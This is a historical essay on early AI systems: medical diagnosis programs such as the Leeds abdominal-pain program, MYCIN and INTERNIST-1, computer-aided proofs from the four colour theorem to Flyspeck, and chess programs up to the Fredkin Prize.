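The psychologist Paul Meehl had already given reason to think a formula might do well. In a 1954 book he reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether psychiatric patients would recover or prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. A formula weighs the same facts in the same way every time, which people find difficult. But Meehl also argued that if a formula predicts a man will go to the cinema this week, a clinician who knows he has just broken his leg should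 overrule it.

### Bayes' rule and abdominal pain

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a disease D in a patient who has a finding F:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

Here P(D) is how common the disease is among such patients, P(F | D) is how often people with the disease have the finding, and P(F) is how often the finding occurs among all the patients.

In this example, a patient arrives at a surgical ward with sudden abdominal pain. Of 304 such patients in Leeds in 1971, 28% had appendicitis, 49% had pain that had no apparent cause or needed no surgery, and 23% had something else. This patient's pain is in the lower right of the abdomen, and the muscles there tense when a doctor presses on them (called guarding). The table below uses the Leeds percentages for the three groups and invented frequencies for the two findings.

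| Disease | Share of patients | Lower-right pain | Guarding | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.1470 | 79% |
| Non-specific pain | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0294 | 16% |
| Anything else | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0092 | 5% |

Each product estimates the share of all patients who have that disease and both findings. Dividing each product by their total, 0.1856, gives the probability of each disease. The probability of appendicitis rises from 28% to 55% with the first finding and to 79% with the second.

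Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same disease. If someone entered the lower-right pain twice under different names, the calculation would raise the probability of appendicitis from 55% to 77%, although the second entry adds no information. Real symptoms often provide overlapping information, so a program that makes this assumption tends to produce probabilities that are too extreme, though it can still rank the right disease first.

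### The Leeds trial

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built a program that applied this calculation to seven categories of abdominal pain, using frequencies from earlier patients. They tested it for eleven months in 1971 on the 304 patients just described. The team entered what the registrar, a surgeon in training, found when he first saw each patient. They kept the computer's answer from the doctors in charge so it could not influence them. An operation settled most of the specific diagnoses.

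The program's first-ranked diagnosis was correct in 279 cases (91.8%), compared with 77.0% for the registrars and 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. The registrars are the fairest comparison because they worked from the same findings as the program. The senior doctors had an advantage over the program because they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, a mistake the senior doctors made 27 times.

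De Dombal's team counted ten patients as failures although the program could not have diagnosed them correctly. Eight had diseases outside its seven categories, and for the other two the doctors could not agree on the findings to enter. Leaving these patients out would have raised the score to 94.9%, but the team thought the lower figure was closer to what a hospital could expect.

The trial took place in a single surgical unit, and someone still had to examine the abdomen and decide whether the muscles were tense. Later programs could read medical images directly. De Dombal's group compared their program to a stethoscope, which helps a doctor but doesn't get credit for the diagnosis, and they did not claim to have created "computer diagnosis".

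### MYCIN's rules

The Leeds method needs to know how often each finding occurs in each disease, and for most of medicine nobody had reliable figures. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that some researchers in the early 1970s rejected the older probabilistic methods and that the first expert systems appeared in the same period. An expert system is a program that reasons with rules or facts taken from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed to advise on treating serious infections. It had about 500 rules, according to *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board*, a review of AI in medicine. In plain English, one of them runs:

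*If the organism is gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.*

(Gram-positive bacteria keep a certain dye when a laboratory stains them.) The number 0.7 is a certainty factor, a specialist's judgement of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The scale runs from −1, certainly false, to 1, certainly true. Suppose the laboratory is certain of the stain (1), less sure of the round shape (0.8) and fairly sure of the chains (0.9). MYCIN then calculates as follows:

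1. It takes the lowest of the three numbers, 0.8, because the rule requires all three conditions.
2. It multiplies this by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
3. If a second rule supports streptococcus with a factor of 0.4, it closes that fraction of the remaining gap to certainty: 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.74.

Further support brings the total closer to 1 but never past it. This scheme let specialists contribute what they knew without first collecting statistics. But like the Leeds calculation, it can count the same evidence twice, in this case if two rules depend on the same fact.

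Like the Logic Theorist, MYCIN usually worked backwards from a possible conclusion. To find out whether an organism was a streptococcus, it looked for rules with that conclusion and checked whether their conditions were met, asking the doctor for facts it could not work out. It could also display the rules behind its advice.

### The blinded comparison

In an earlier evaluation of MYCIN, the judges had not been blinded to the source of the advice, and they disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) used blinded judges in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a trainee specialist, a resident and a medical student worked from the same written summaries. They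 had to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism, so the study tested treatment more directly than diagnosis. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, for a total of ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all of them without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part.

The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, the best of them scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN's prescriptions always covered the organism that turned out to be responsible, as did those of three of the five specialists. Its lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, far too small to show that it was better. The result supports the conclusion that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists in cases of this kind,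 though there were only ten cases.

Surprisingly, the judges rated almost half the prescriptions by members of a leading university department unacceptable. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin alone, as four of the judges would have done. The other four would have added a second drug, and they rated its advice unacceptable. Blinding the judges removed prejudice against a computer, but in cases like this one specialists had no agreed right answer to judge against.

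### Knowledge as the source of power

In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and former student of Simon's, drew on MYCIN and DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, to argue that an expert program gets its power mainly from specialist knowledge and much less from its general method of reasoning. Simon and Newell had relied on general heuristics, but Feigenbaum expected the knowledge to change with each subject while the reasoning part stayed simple.

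MYCIN's success looked repeatable. The Stanford group removed the program's medical rules and kept the rest as a framework, to which others added rules for tasks such as interpreting lung tests. If a program with a few hundred rules could match a specialist in infections, interviews with engineers, geologists or lawyers might produce similar programs for their professions. Thousands of expert systems followed, and some did useful work.

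MYCIN's score fits Feigenbaum's view but did not test it, because Yu and colleagues did not vary the knowledge and the reasoning separately. The Leeds program complicates that view, because it beat senior surgeons at diagnosis using only frequencies and a formula, with no rules from specialists. Knowledge mattered in both programs, but it did not have to come from questioning experts. Each program also worked on a narrow problem, so neither result showed what would happen when the knowledge had to cover a whole field.

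### INTERNIST-1 and the published hard cases

A group at the University of Pittsburgh tried to cover all of internal medicine with a program called INTERNIST-1. Jack Myers, one of the most admired diagnosticians in the United States, worked on it with the computer scientist Harry Pople. By 1982, after 15 person-years of work, it described more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings.

The program gave each disease points for the patient's findings that the disease could explain. It subtracted points for expected findings the patient lacked and for important findings the disease left unexplained. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both. When a disease led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points, the program accepted that diagnosis, set aside the findings it explained, and repeated the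 process on the rest.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested the program on 19 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In cases of this kind, an invited discussant works through a puzzling illness before a pathologist reveals the answer. (Researchers later used such cases to test language models.) The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was stated definitely or put at the top of a list of possibilities.

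| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 did nearly as well as the doctors who had treated the patients but much worse than the discussants. Miller and colleagues had considered 42 cases but dropped 23 because the program's knowledge base did not include all the major diagnoses. De Dombal's team had counted such patients as failures. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how well the program reasons about diseases in its knowledge base, which was closer to this study's purpose, but it overstates how often the program would help with difficult cases. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

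INTERNIST-1's most frequent fault was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps to bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium. In another case it could not determine whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumour instead of pancreatitis. The program made these mistakes because it had no representation of causes, anatomy or time. It already had a very large store of facts about which findings go with which diseases, and more facts of that kind would not have prevented the mistakes.

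### Why good scores did not lead to routine use

Neither MYCIN nor INTERNIST-1 entered routine use, partly because each covered a limited range of diseases. MYCIN's test patients all had meningitis, but a real patient arrives with a headache and a fever, and a doctor who can tell that the case is one for MYCIN has already done much of the diagnosis. INTERNIST-1 was broader, covering roughly 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, but Miller and colleagues calculated that a patient with three of these diagnoses would have all three covered only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

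INTERNIST-1 was also slow to use, with a consultation taking 60 to 90 minutes, as Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. In that time the doctor could have read several articles or telephoned a colleague. The doctor needed an account on a computer at Stanford, and had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in and wait. De Dombal's team had avoided most of this work by giving doctors a printed form to fill in.

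Keeping the knowledge up to date took even more labour. Describing one new disease for INTERNIST-1 usually required two to four weeks of full-time reading. Miller notes that the signs of a disease change slowly but recommended treatments can go out of date within a few years, which was a greater problem for a program like MYCIN.

Yu and colleagues left the legal questions open. If a patient came to harm, a court might have to divide the blame among the doctor who took the advice, the specialists who supplied the rules and the programmers. A doctor who had rejected good advice might also have to explain that decision. Disagreement among specialists made these questions harder, because a doctor could follow a MYCIN recommendation of penicillin that half of an expert panel considered unacceptable.

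The programs also lacked common sense. INTERNIST-1's builders had to record that a patient with infrequent periods must be female, one of about 6,500 such relations between findings. John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for cholera, although without other treatment the patient would die of the diarrhoea long before then. The advice might do no harm, but only because a doctor would know this and act on it. Meehl's man with the broken leg illustrates the same problem, that no list of rules includes every ordinary fact that might matter.

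### From oracle to second opinion

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that the early developers, themselves included, had chosen too ambitious a role for their programs. In the oracle model, the doctor hands over the whole case and waits for a diagnosis. The main objection, according to Miller's history, is that doctors usually need help with one part of a difficult case, and few lose all their diagnostic ability.

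The argument that doctors should stay in charge depends partly on how good the programs were. INTERNIST-1 took an hour and did worse than a good discussant, so doctors had little reason to wait for its diagnosis. They would have had more reason to consult a program that was fast and clearly better than specialists. But the argument also rests on a doctor's ability to examine the patient again and notice facts that nobody thought to enter.

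The Pittsburgh group turned INTERNIST-1's knowledge into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), tools for personal computers that answered smaller questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could look up the common signs of a disease, ask what linked a few puzzling findings, or get a critique of a suspected diagnosis. Given a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR listed 135 possible diagnoses, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top.

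Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested four commercial programs: QMR, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult real cases, and both the experts and the programs listed possible diagnoses for each. Depending on the program, the list included the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, and only 19 to 37% of the suggestions were relevant. On average the programs produced fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. These are poor results for a program meant to make the diagnosis itself. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had missed and considered relevant, which is useful in a second opinion. Ordinary doctors might not be able to pick those two out of a long list of irrelevant ones, and Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only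 for physicians who could.

Studies of doctors working with a computer gave more direct evidence. De Dombal's team extended the Leeds trial to 552 patients and found that the doctors' own performance improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose again after the trial ended. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres before and after the program was introduced. The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of burst appendices fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Both studies compared different periods, so they can't separate the effect of the program's calculation from that of careful forms, training and feedback, which limits what they show about machine diagnosis.

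Reminder programs had an even simpler task. In Indianapolis, Clement McDonald had a program search patients' records for situations that called for action, such as a test that was due. He reported in 1976 that doctors acted in 51% of these situations with a reminder and in 22% without one. The doctors already knew what to do and had overlooked it, so the program did not need to contain more medical knowledge than they had.

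Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, accepted that no single diagnostic system was widely used. But he called this misleading, because many kinds of diagnostic program, most of them simple, had become ubiquitous. For example, many electrocardiographs already printed a provisional interpretation beside the heartbeat trace.

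## What counted as a theorem proved by computer, 1976 to 2014

In 1976 two mathematicians announced a proof that relied on more than a thousand hours of computer time, and their colleagues disagreed about whether it was a proof. Mathematics had seemed to have a firmer standard than medical diagnosis, where specialists could disagree about what was right, since a proof either works or doesn't.

### The four colour theorem

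The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, traces the problem back to the 1850s. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, solved it by contradiction. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. Appel and Haken described two ideas that together rule out such a map:

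- A set of configurations (small arrangements of countries) is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. In the nineteenth century Alfred Kempe showed that every map of the standard kind has a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, so these four cases form an unavoidable set.
- A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. Take a country with three neighbours. Merge it with one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the border. The three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country, so the map did not need five.

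If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, no map needs five colours. Kempe thought he had shown this for his four cases, but his argument failed for a country with five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with 1,834 larger configurations, and later with 1,482, according to the encyclopedia article *Four color theorem*. A computer tested whether each one was reducible. People checked the argument that the set was unavoidable, which filled more than 400 pages.

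The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do this with the reducibility calculations. People believed the result because they believed the computer had worked properly, which is the kind of reason one has for trusting an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem would change what mathematicians meant by "proof". Secco and Pereira (2017) describe how the dispute came to focus on Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

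The objection is right about how people came to know the theorem, but it applies to more than computers. A mathematician who cites a long proof from a journal usually trusts the author and the referees without checking every step. The 400 pages were also hard to survey, and the most serious error found in the years after publication was in that part of the argument. Appel and Haken published a corrected version in 1989. The calculations could at least be repeated, and the journal's editors insisted on a check by an independently written program.

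Doubts about the proof of the four color theorem lasted into the 1990s. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues wrote that it had "not been fully accepted", because nobody could verify the computer's part by hand and the part meant for human readers was so complicated. They produced a simpler proof of the same general kind. *Four and More Colors of Mathematics* (2023) credits such simplifications with winning full acceptance and notes that, ironically, they gave computers more of the work.

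Hardly anyone thought the computer had discovered the proof. Mathematicians had reduced the problem to a finite list of cases, and the computer went through the list. Simon and Newell had published a prediction in 1958 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, denies that the proof fulfilled this prediction.

### AM and the claim of mathematical discovery

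Also in 1976, Douglas Lenat completed *AM*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford on a program of the same name that proposed concepts and conjectures but could not prove them (Lenat, 1976). Lenat gave the program definitions of 115 simple concepts, such as set, equality and deletion, along with about 250 heuristics. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, generalising it or looking for a pattern, with reasons for doing each. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and added any promising new concept to its stock.

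From these beginnings AM arrived at counting numbers, multiplication, factors and primes. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs some of the steps. When some examples of a concept, but not all, were also examples of another, one heuristic defined the overlap as a new concept. Some factorisations are pairs, such as 7 = 1 × 7, and others are longer. AM defined the numbers that factor into such pairs, which are the primes. Another heuristic restricted a known operation to an interesting special case. When AM restricted addition to primes, it found that the sums covered the even numbers, and so proposed Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

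Lenat wrote that AM had found no mathematics "new-to-Mankind" purely on its own, though it had inspired a couple of new results. Other researchers were interested in the claim that a few hundred simple rules could reproduce a good part of the growth of elementary mathematics. Stephen Wolfram, who later created the program Mathematica, was dismissive when Lenat told him about AM in the early 1980s. He asked which theorems it had discovered, and what Lenat had put in and got out, as Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*.

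The concept of number shows why this was a good question. AM had generalised "equal lists" to "lists of the same size". A heuristic called Canonize then made any two lists of the same size identical by replacing every element with the letter T, so a list of five animals and a list of five towns both became T T T T T. Lenat saw that these rows of Ts could stand for numbers and named the concept "Numbers". Haase argues that this name supplied the connection between a row of five Ts and the class of all lists with five elements, because AM itself had only a special kind of list. He accepts that this could be dismissed as a philosophical complaint, but he also found a practical fault. Canonize recognised only a few built-in kinds of similarity and could do nothing with its own results, so it worked only once.

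Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a paper also called *AM*, used the program to illustrate a wider problem in AI: researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others nothing to build on. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. Lenat largely agreed with their general point but wished they had chosen a different program. He conceded that the rules listed in his thesis did not match the code one for one, since the code sometimes combined several listed rules into one large block. But he denied hiding special tricks for mathematics in the code, and said that much of AM's power came from writing and testing very short Lisp programs.

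Lenat's fuller answer, written with Brown, appeared in the same volume of the journal. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributed much of AM's success to the way it represented concepts. Each concept was a short piece of Lisp, a language well suited to elementary mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. This helps to explain why AM did well at first and then stalled. As its concepts moved away from sets, it needed new heuristics suited to them, which it could not find.

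The computer scientist Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had followed up to find out why it worked. That is too harsh on Lenat, who removed and altered parts of the program in his thesis, tried it on plane geometry, and spent years on a successor, Eurisko. But the follow-up weakens the original claim, because if AM's rediscoveries owed much to the choice of language, they are poor evidence that the same heuristics would make discoveries elsewhere.

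### The Fredkin Foundation's prizes

By the 1980s, one computer had checked a famous theorem but had not found the argument itself, and another had proposed famous conjectures but proved none of them. That decade the Fredkin Foundation, which already offered a prize for a computer that became world chess champion, tried to define a real milestone in mathematics. *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* (Amarel, 1984) relayed the announcement that Woody Bledsoe, a theorem-proving researcher at the University of Texas, would lead a committee to write the rules. Its members included John McCarthy and several leading mathematicians. The American Mathematical Society took over the awards in the mid-1980s.

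The largest ambition belonged to the Leibniz Prize, for a substantial theorem "in which the computer played a major role". The American Mathematical Society's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* gives these criteria:

- The result should be good enough for one of the better mathematical journals, and should also be a candidate for one of the society's established prizes "or even a Fields Medal", among the highest honours in mathematics.
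- The proof should be at least as sophisticated as the proofs of classical theorems were when they first appeared. The fundamental theorem of algebra is one of the examples.
- The program's role "should not be mere auxiliary". It might contribute new techniques, original and meaningful definitions, interesting intermediate results or wider applications, and any one of these would be enough.

These rules set requirements for both the theorem's importance and the computer's contribution. The four colour theorem was important enough, but the computer's part in it was auxiliary. AM had produced definitions, the best of which mathematicians already knew, but no theorem. The criteria still left much to the judges' discretion. They included an admission that the program's role was hard to define, and whether a theorem deserves a Fields Medal is a matter of opinion, unlike the result of a chess game.

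The society lists no winner of the Leibniz Prize. The foundation also created two lesser awards. The Milestone Prize, for foundational work, went to Hao Wang in 1983, to Alan Robinson in 1984 and to Bledsoe himself in 1991. Robinson had invented resolution, a single rule of inference that many later theorem provers used. The Current Prize, for promising research in progress, went to Larry Wos and Steven Winker of Argonne National Laboratory in 1983, and to Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore in 1991. All of these awards were for methods. The foundation later withdrew its support.

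### The Robbins problem

Wos and Winker had already been working on the problem that came closest. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or", "and" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference, and the third is:

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

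Herbert Robbins suggested soon afterwards that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra satisfies Robbins's three equations. The problem was whether anything that satisfies them must be a Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not prove that it must, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

In 1979 Winker began looking for extra conditions that would make the proof work. Working by hand, with ideas from computer searches, he showed that it is enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). Proving that such elements exist was a much easier task for a program than proving Huntington's equation, and William McCune, also at Argonne, gave that task to his program EQP. EQP started from Robbins's equation and the claim that n(x + y) never equals n(x), and searched for a contradiction.

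It did so by deriving new equations, replacing parts of one equation with equal expressions taken from another. A simple derivation of this kind runs as follows:

1. Let u stand for n(x + y) and v for n(x + n(y)). Robbins's equation then says that n(u + v) = x.
2. The equation holds for any two elements, so it also holds for u and v: n(n(u + v) + n(u + n(v))) = u.
3. Replace n(u + v) with x, which gives n(x + n(u + n(v))) = u.

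The last line is a new equation, which EQP could use in further derivations. The number of possible equations grows explosively, as the number of positions does in chess. EQP limited the growth by discarding equations above a certain length and by treating sums that differ only in order or grouping as the same, which avoided time spent rearranging them. It had no representation of what the equations were about. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that the successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory and ended on 10 October 1996. According to Beeson, the proof was only fifteen lines long, and nobody noticed for a day that the program had finished.

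*The New York Times* reported the proof on its front page in December under the headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power", and said that people would have called it creative if a human had thought of it. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory were pleased, but in *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* they objected to the newspaper's statement that computers had previously proved only easy conjectures. They also knew of no practical use for the theorem and only a few theoretical ones. Some mathematicians wondered whether people had tried hard enough to prove it, though Tarski's failure suggested they had. Others were unmoved, including Dubuque (1996), who reposted an old message of his on brute force and intuition in an online discussion and said that the Robbins proof gave him nothing to add.

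Beeson considers that this result fulfilled Simon and Newell's prediction, some thirty years late. The theorem was new, and the computer found the proof. Winker had chosen the target, but EQP also proved, in a separate run in 1996, that reaching it was enough to prove the conjecture, so the computer did a much larger share of the work than it had for the four colour theorem. The case is weaker for the part of the prediction about a computer discovering an important theorem. Robbins had supplied the conjecture, and the result mattered mostly to people interested in systems of axioms. McCune published it in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*, a journal for specialists in theorem proving. The program did more than assist, as the Leibniz Prize required, but the theorem was clearly not important enough for a Fields Medal.

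An earlier candidate did meet Simon and Newell's deadline. In 1966 someone using an interactive prover called SAM to prove a known theorem noticed that one of the equations the program had derived along the way answered an open question. Beeson, writing a few years after the Robbins proof, put the number of theorems first proved by computer at under a hundred. He did not expect a computer to answer a famous open question with a proof of hundreds of pages any time soon.

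### How a proof checker works

McCune thought "proofs found by programs are always questionable". People could check EQP's short proof by hand, but he wanted a more general way to check proofs. EQP could not produce a fully detailed proof, so he used its output to guide Otter, an older program that could. A third program then checked each step. This checker was simple enough for people to inspect, so they did not have to trust EQP or Otter.

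Modern proof checkers, also called proof assistants, build this separation into their design. In HOL Light, written mainly by John Harrison, every proved statement is an object of type "theorem". Only a small central part of the program, the kernel, can create these objects. The kernel has three axioms, ten rules of inference and a way of adding definitions. One rule takes the theorems A = B and B = C and returns the theorem A = C, or an error if the middle terms don't match.

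Users can write much larger tools that search for proofs or carry out calculations, but these tools must call the kernel for every step. A faulty tool may fail or prove something nobody wanted, but it cannot prove a false statement unless the kernel or the software beneath it has a fault. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long, and many people have examined it.

In 2004 Georges Gonthier used a proof checker called Coq to verify the whole proof of the four colour theorem, including the calculations. People still can't survey that proof, so Tymoczko's objection, taken strictly, still applies. But they now have to read the statement that was proved and trust Coq, a general program that others have tested on many unrelated theorems, instead of trusting 400 pages of hand checking and a set of special-purpose programs.

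### Flyspeck and the Kepler conjecture

The largest project of this kind began because referees gave up checking a proof of Kepler's conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It reduced the problem to a single ball and its neighbours. A computer listed every pattern of neighbours that might be denser than the pyramid, and further calculations ruled out each one.

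The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that they worked for years until they were exhausted and quit. They had a "strong degree of conviction" that the approach was correct, but they could not certify all of it, and the full proof did not appear until 2006. In 2003 Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof instead.

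Its main theorem is short enough for a mathematician to check by eye. For every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of ball centres within a distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

Dividing by r³ gives the density. The second term, which allows for balls near the edge, becomes c/r and approaches zero as r grows.

*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) divides the work into a written argument and three bodies of calculation. The written argument takes about five hours to check on one processor. The hardest calculations prove nearly a thousand inequalities by dividing the range of possible values into small boxes and computing guaranteed limits for each box. Every arithmetic step had to pass through the kernel, so this part took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team finished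 in 2014, after an estimated 20 years of human work by groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi.

Flyspeck settled the doubts about Kepler's conjecture, but it verified a different version of the proof from the one the referees had read. Hales had rewritten the argument using a way of dividing space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, and the team formalised this version. They also corrected hundreds of small errors. The worst, in the most difficult estimate of the original proof, could be repaired, which suggests that the referees' cautious confidence was justified.

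Hales points to a weakness in how two parts of the proof were joined. The team checked the list of possible patterns in another proof assistant, Isabelle, then translated the resulting statement by hand into HOL Light and assumed it there. A mistake in the translation could leave a gap in the overall proof even if both parts are correct. Several groups have rerun the checks, and Mark Adams confirmed the main part in a third system, so a serious error is unlikely. Hales and colleagues rate a HOL Light proof as more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has passed ordinary peer review.

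### Finding a proof and checking one

EQP found a proof that people had missed for sixty years, while in Flyspeck, HOL Light confirmed an argument that people had already worked out. For this reason Beeson leaves proof checking out of his history of machines doing mathematics. Flyspeck is strong evidence that Kepler was right, but it provides little evidence about whether a computer could have come up with the proof.

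Checking also took a great deal of human work. A computer can check a formal proof in hours or days, but someone has to write it first, including every step that a mathematician would normally skip. Hales had worked full-time on the original proof for under five years. The formal version took eleven, and he spent much of his own time looking up the names of theorems that the checker already had, in about ten thousand recorded searches. A program that could fill in the skipped steps would also have to find proofs, though mostly small and routine ones.

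The American Mathematical Society has since revived its Milestone Prize, which originally honoured people who got computers to find proofs. The new *Milestone Prize for Foundational Work in Formal Verification* (2026) is for work that makes proofs easier to check. It offers $5,000 a year, paid for by a fund that supports AI in mathematics.

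## Chess from rating ladder to Deep Blue, 1968 to 1997

The Fredkin Foundation's prizes for chess were much easier to define than its prizes for mathematics, and by 1997 all the chess prizes had winners. Chess players already had ratings, titles and a world champion, so a sponsor could state in advance how well a machine had to play.

### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, as he recalled in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's stake.

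The bet was more modest than Simon's prediction of a computer world champion, and it named a particular opponent. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, which ran on a large mainframe, in Toronto. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth. He had prepared specifically for a machine, and mostly aimed for quiet positions with no immediate threats, where the program had little to calculate and could not make a long-term plan.

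McCarthy and Michie lost the bet, but their prediction was off by only eleven years. In December 1989 Levy lost all four games he played against Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Elo ratings

A bet against one man shows only whether a program can beat him. Ratings allow a comparison with thousands of players. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system that most chess organisations use, and the international federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. It predicts a player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives this close approximation:

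Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

In late 1988 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2760, and the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen had 2560. The 200-point difference gave Kasparov an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>) = 1 / 1.316, or 0.76 per game. Over 100 games he could reach this average with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant. FIDE's rules (2023) set the constant at 10 for players who have reached 2400. If Larsen had beaten Kasparov once, he would have gained 10 × (1 − 0.24) = 7.6 points.

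The ratings let programmers measure steady progress without having to beat a famous player. But only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from different federations' lists are not directly comparable. A rating also summarises results against many opponents, and is a poor guide to how a program would do against someone like Levy, who had studied its weaknesses.

### The three steps of the Fredkin Prize

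The computer scientist Edward Fredkin established the chess prize in 1980. It had three steps, and the Chess Programming Wiki lists the winners:

| Bar | Sum | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Master | $5,000 | Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories, for Belle |
| International master | $10,000 | Five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, for Deep Thought |
| Victory over the world champion | $100,000 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane of IBM, for Deep Blue |

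Even with ratings available, people described the second bar differently. Time magazine reported that the prize was for a grandmaster's rating, one level above international master. In a message to the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter, Hsu gave the actual condition as a performance of over 2500 across 25 consecutive games. He was using the American scale, on which ratings ran about 70 to 100 points higher than FIDE's. A 2500 rating was typical of a grandmaster on FIDE's scale but closer to international master level on the American one.

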